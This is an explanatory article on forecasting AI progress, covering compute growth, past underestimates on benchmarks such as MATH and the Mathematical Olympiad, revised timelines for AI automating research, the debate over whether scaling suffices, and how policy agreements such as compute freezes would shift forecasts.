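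But a slowdown in compute would also limit the agents, which researchers are using more and more. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. For now, slower growth in compute would probably slow progress by a little less than the rule predicts.

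### How past forecasts have fared

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected about 13 percent, but the best score was 50 percent. Google's Minerva, which achieved it, was very large, but Google had also trained it on mathematical text and had it write out its working. The forecasters could have predicted the growth in compute correctly and still missed much of the gain.

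The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. The AI experts who took part expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected this in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Specialists were surprised again in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

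Knowing that growth in one input must slow has not been enough to predict a slowdown in capability. In May 2025, Epoch AI warned that gains from reasoning models might slow within about a year, because developers could not keep increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months. The argument about compute was sound, but its index showed no slowdown in capability by September 2026.

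Forecasters have also overestimated progress on some measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But the scenario's figures for the length of real research tasks were more than 100 times too high, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

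*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. New measurements were part of the reason, but Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon such an AI would need, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

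In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. They take the speed-up minus one, estimate how fast that number doubles, and project it forward. A speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2 times after one doubling and 3 times after two. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it relies on companies' estimates of their own productivity.

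METR's report on Anthropic then moved their dates again. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027. After reading the same report, Mowshowitz put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks that, after Anthropic's redactions, the report "is missing too much". Forecasters should update on new evidence, but if one report can move a date by a year or more, the date was not very precise.

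### Is another idea needed?

Some leading researchers think extending current methods cannot lead to human-level AI. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that research would now matter more. He argued that models learn far less from each example than people do and apply what they learn less reliably to new situations. He doubted that 100 times more compute would change this, and thought a system that learned as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

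Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world, goes further. In September 2026 he still said that large language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If either man is right, a precise forecast of compute would help little in predicting when the final step will happen, and forecasters would have to use the waiting-time calculation instead.

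The usual reply is that current methods keep working. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 12 points in the ten months after Sutskever's interview. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem open since 1859, with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof would be evidence that current methods can produce important new mathematics.

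But a program can check answers in mathematics, and Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving for some time before stalling. Tests of judgment support his view a little better. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluations, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

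The two views are also less opposed than they seem. Someone who said in 2023 that language models needed a new idea to reason well could claim to have been right, because reasoning training arrived in 2024. Several companies already had the chips to use it immediately. Another missing idea might be found just as quickly, particularly if AI is speeding up the search. If AI doubled a 10 percent yearly rate of discovery, the median wait would fall from 7 years to 3.5, though the range would still be wide, from 3 months to 15 years.

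### Forecasts that depend on policy

Even a forecast based entirely on inputs assumes that companies will keep buying and using them. Governments or companies could agree to stop a race, and developers had already paused some training in 2026. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their November forecast.

The effect of an agreement would depend on what it restricted. If it froze training compute for a year while efficiency kept improving threefold, effective compute would triple that year instead of growing 15-fold, and later capabilities would arrive about seven months late (12 × log 5 / log 15). If developers kept installing chips during the freeze, they could make up part of that delay afterwards with larger training runs.

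Combining the possibilities into a single date can be misleading. Suppose a capability will arrive in 12 months unless an agreement delays it by two years, and the chance of such an agreement is 30 percent. The average arrival time is about 19 months, but the capability will arrive after either 12 months or 36. A forecaster would do better to give both dates and the chance of an agreement.

OpenAI has proposed using pre-training perplexity to pace development. If companies agreed on how fast perplexity could fall, forecasters could use the agreement to predict its path. But perplexity does not capture the effects of reasoning training, so models could keep getting more capable even if their perplexity did not change.
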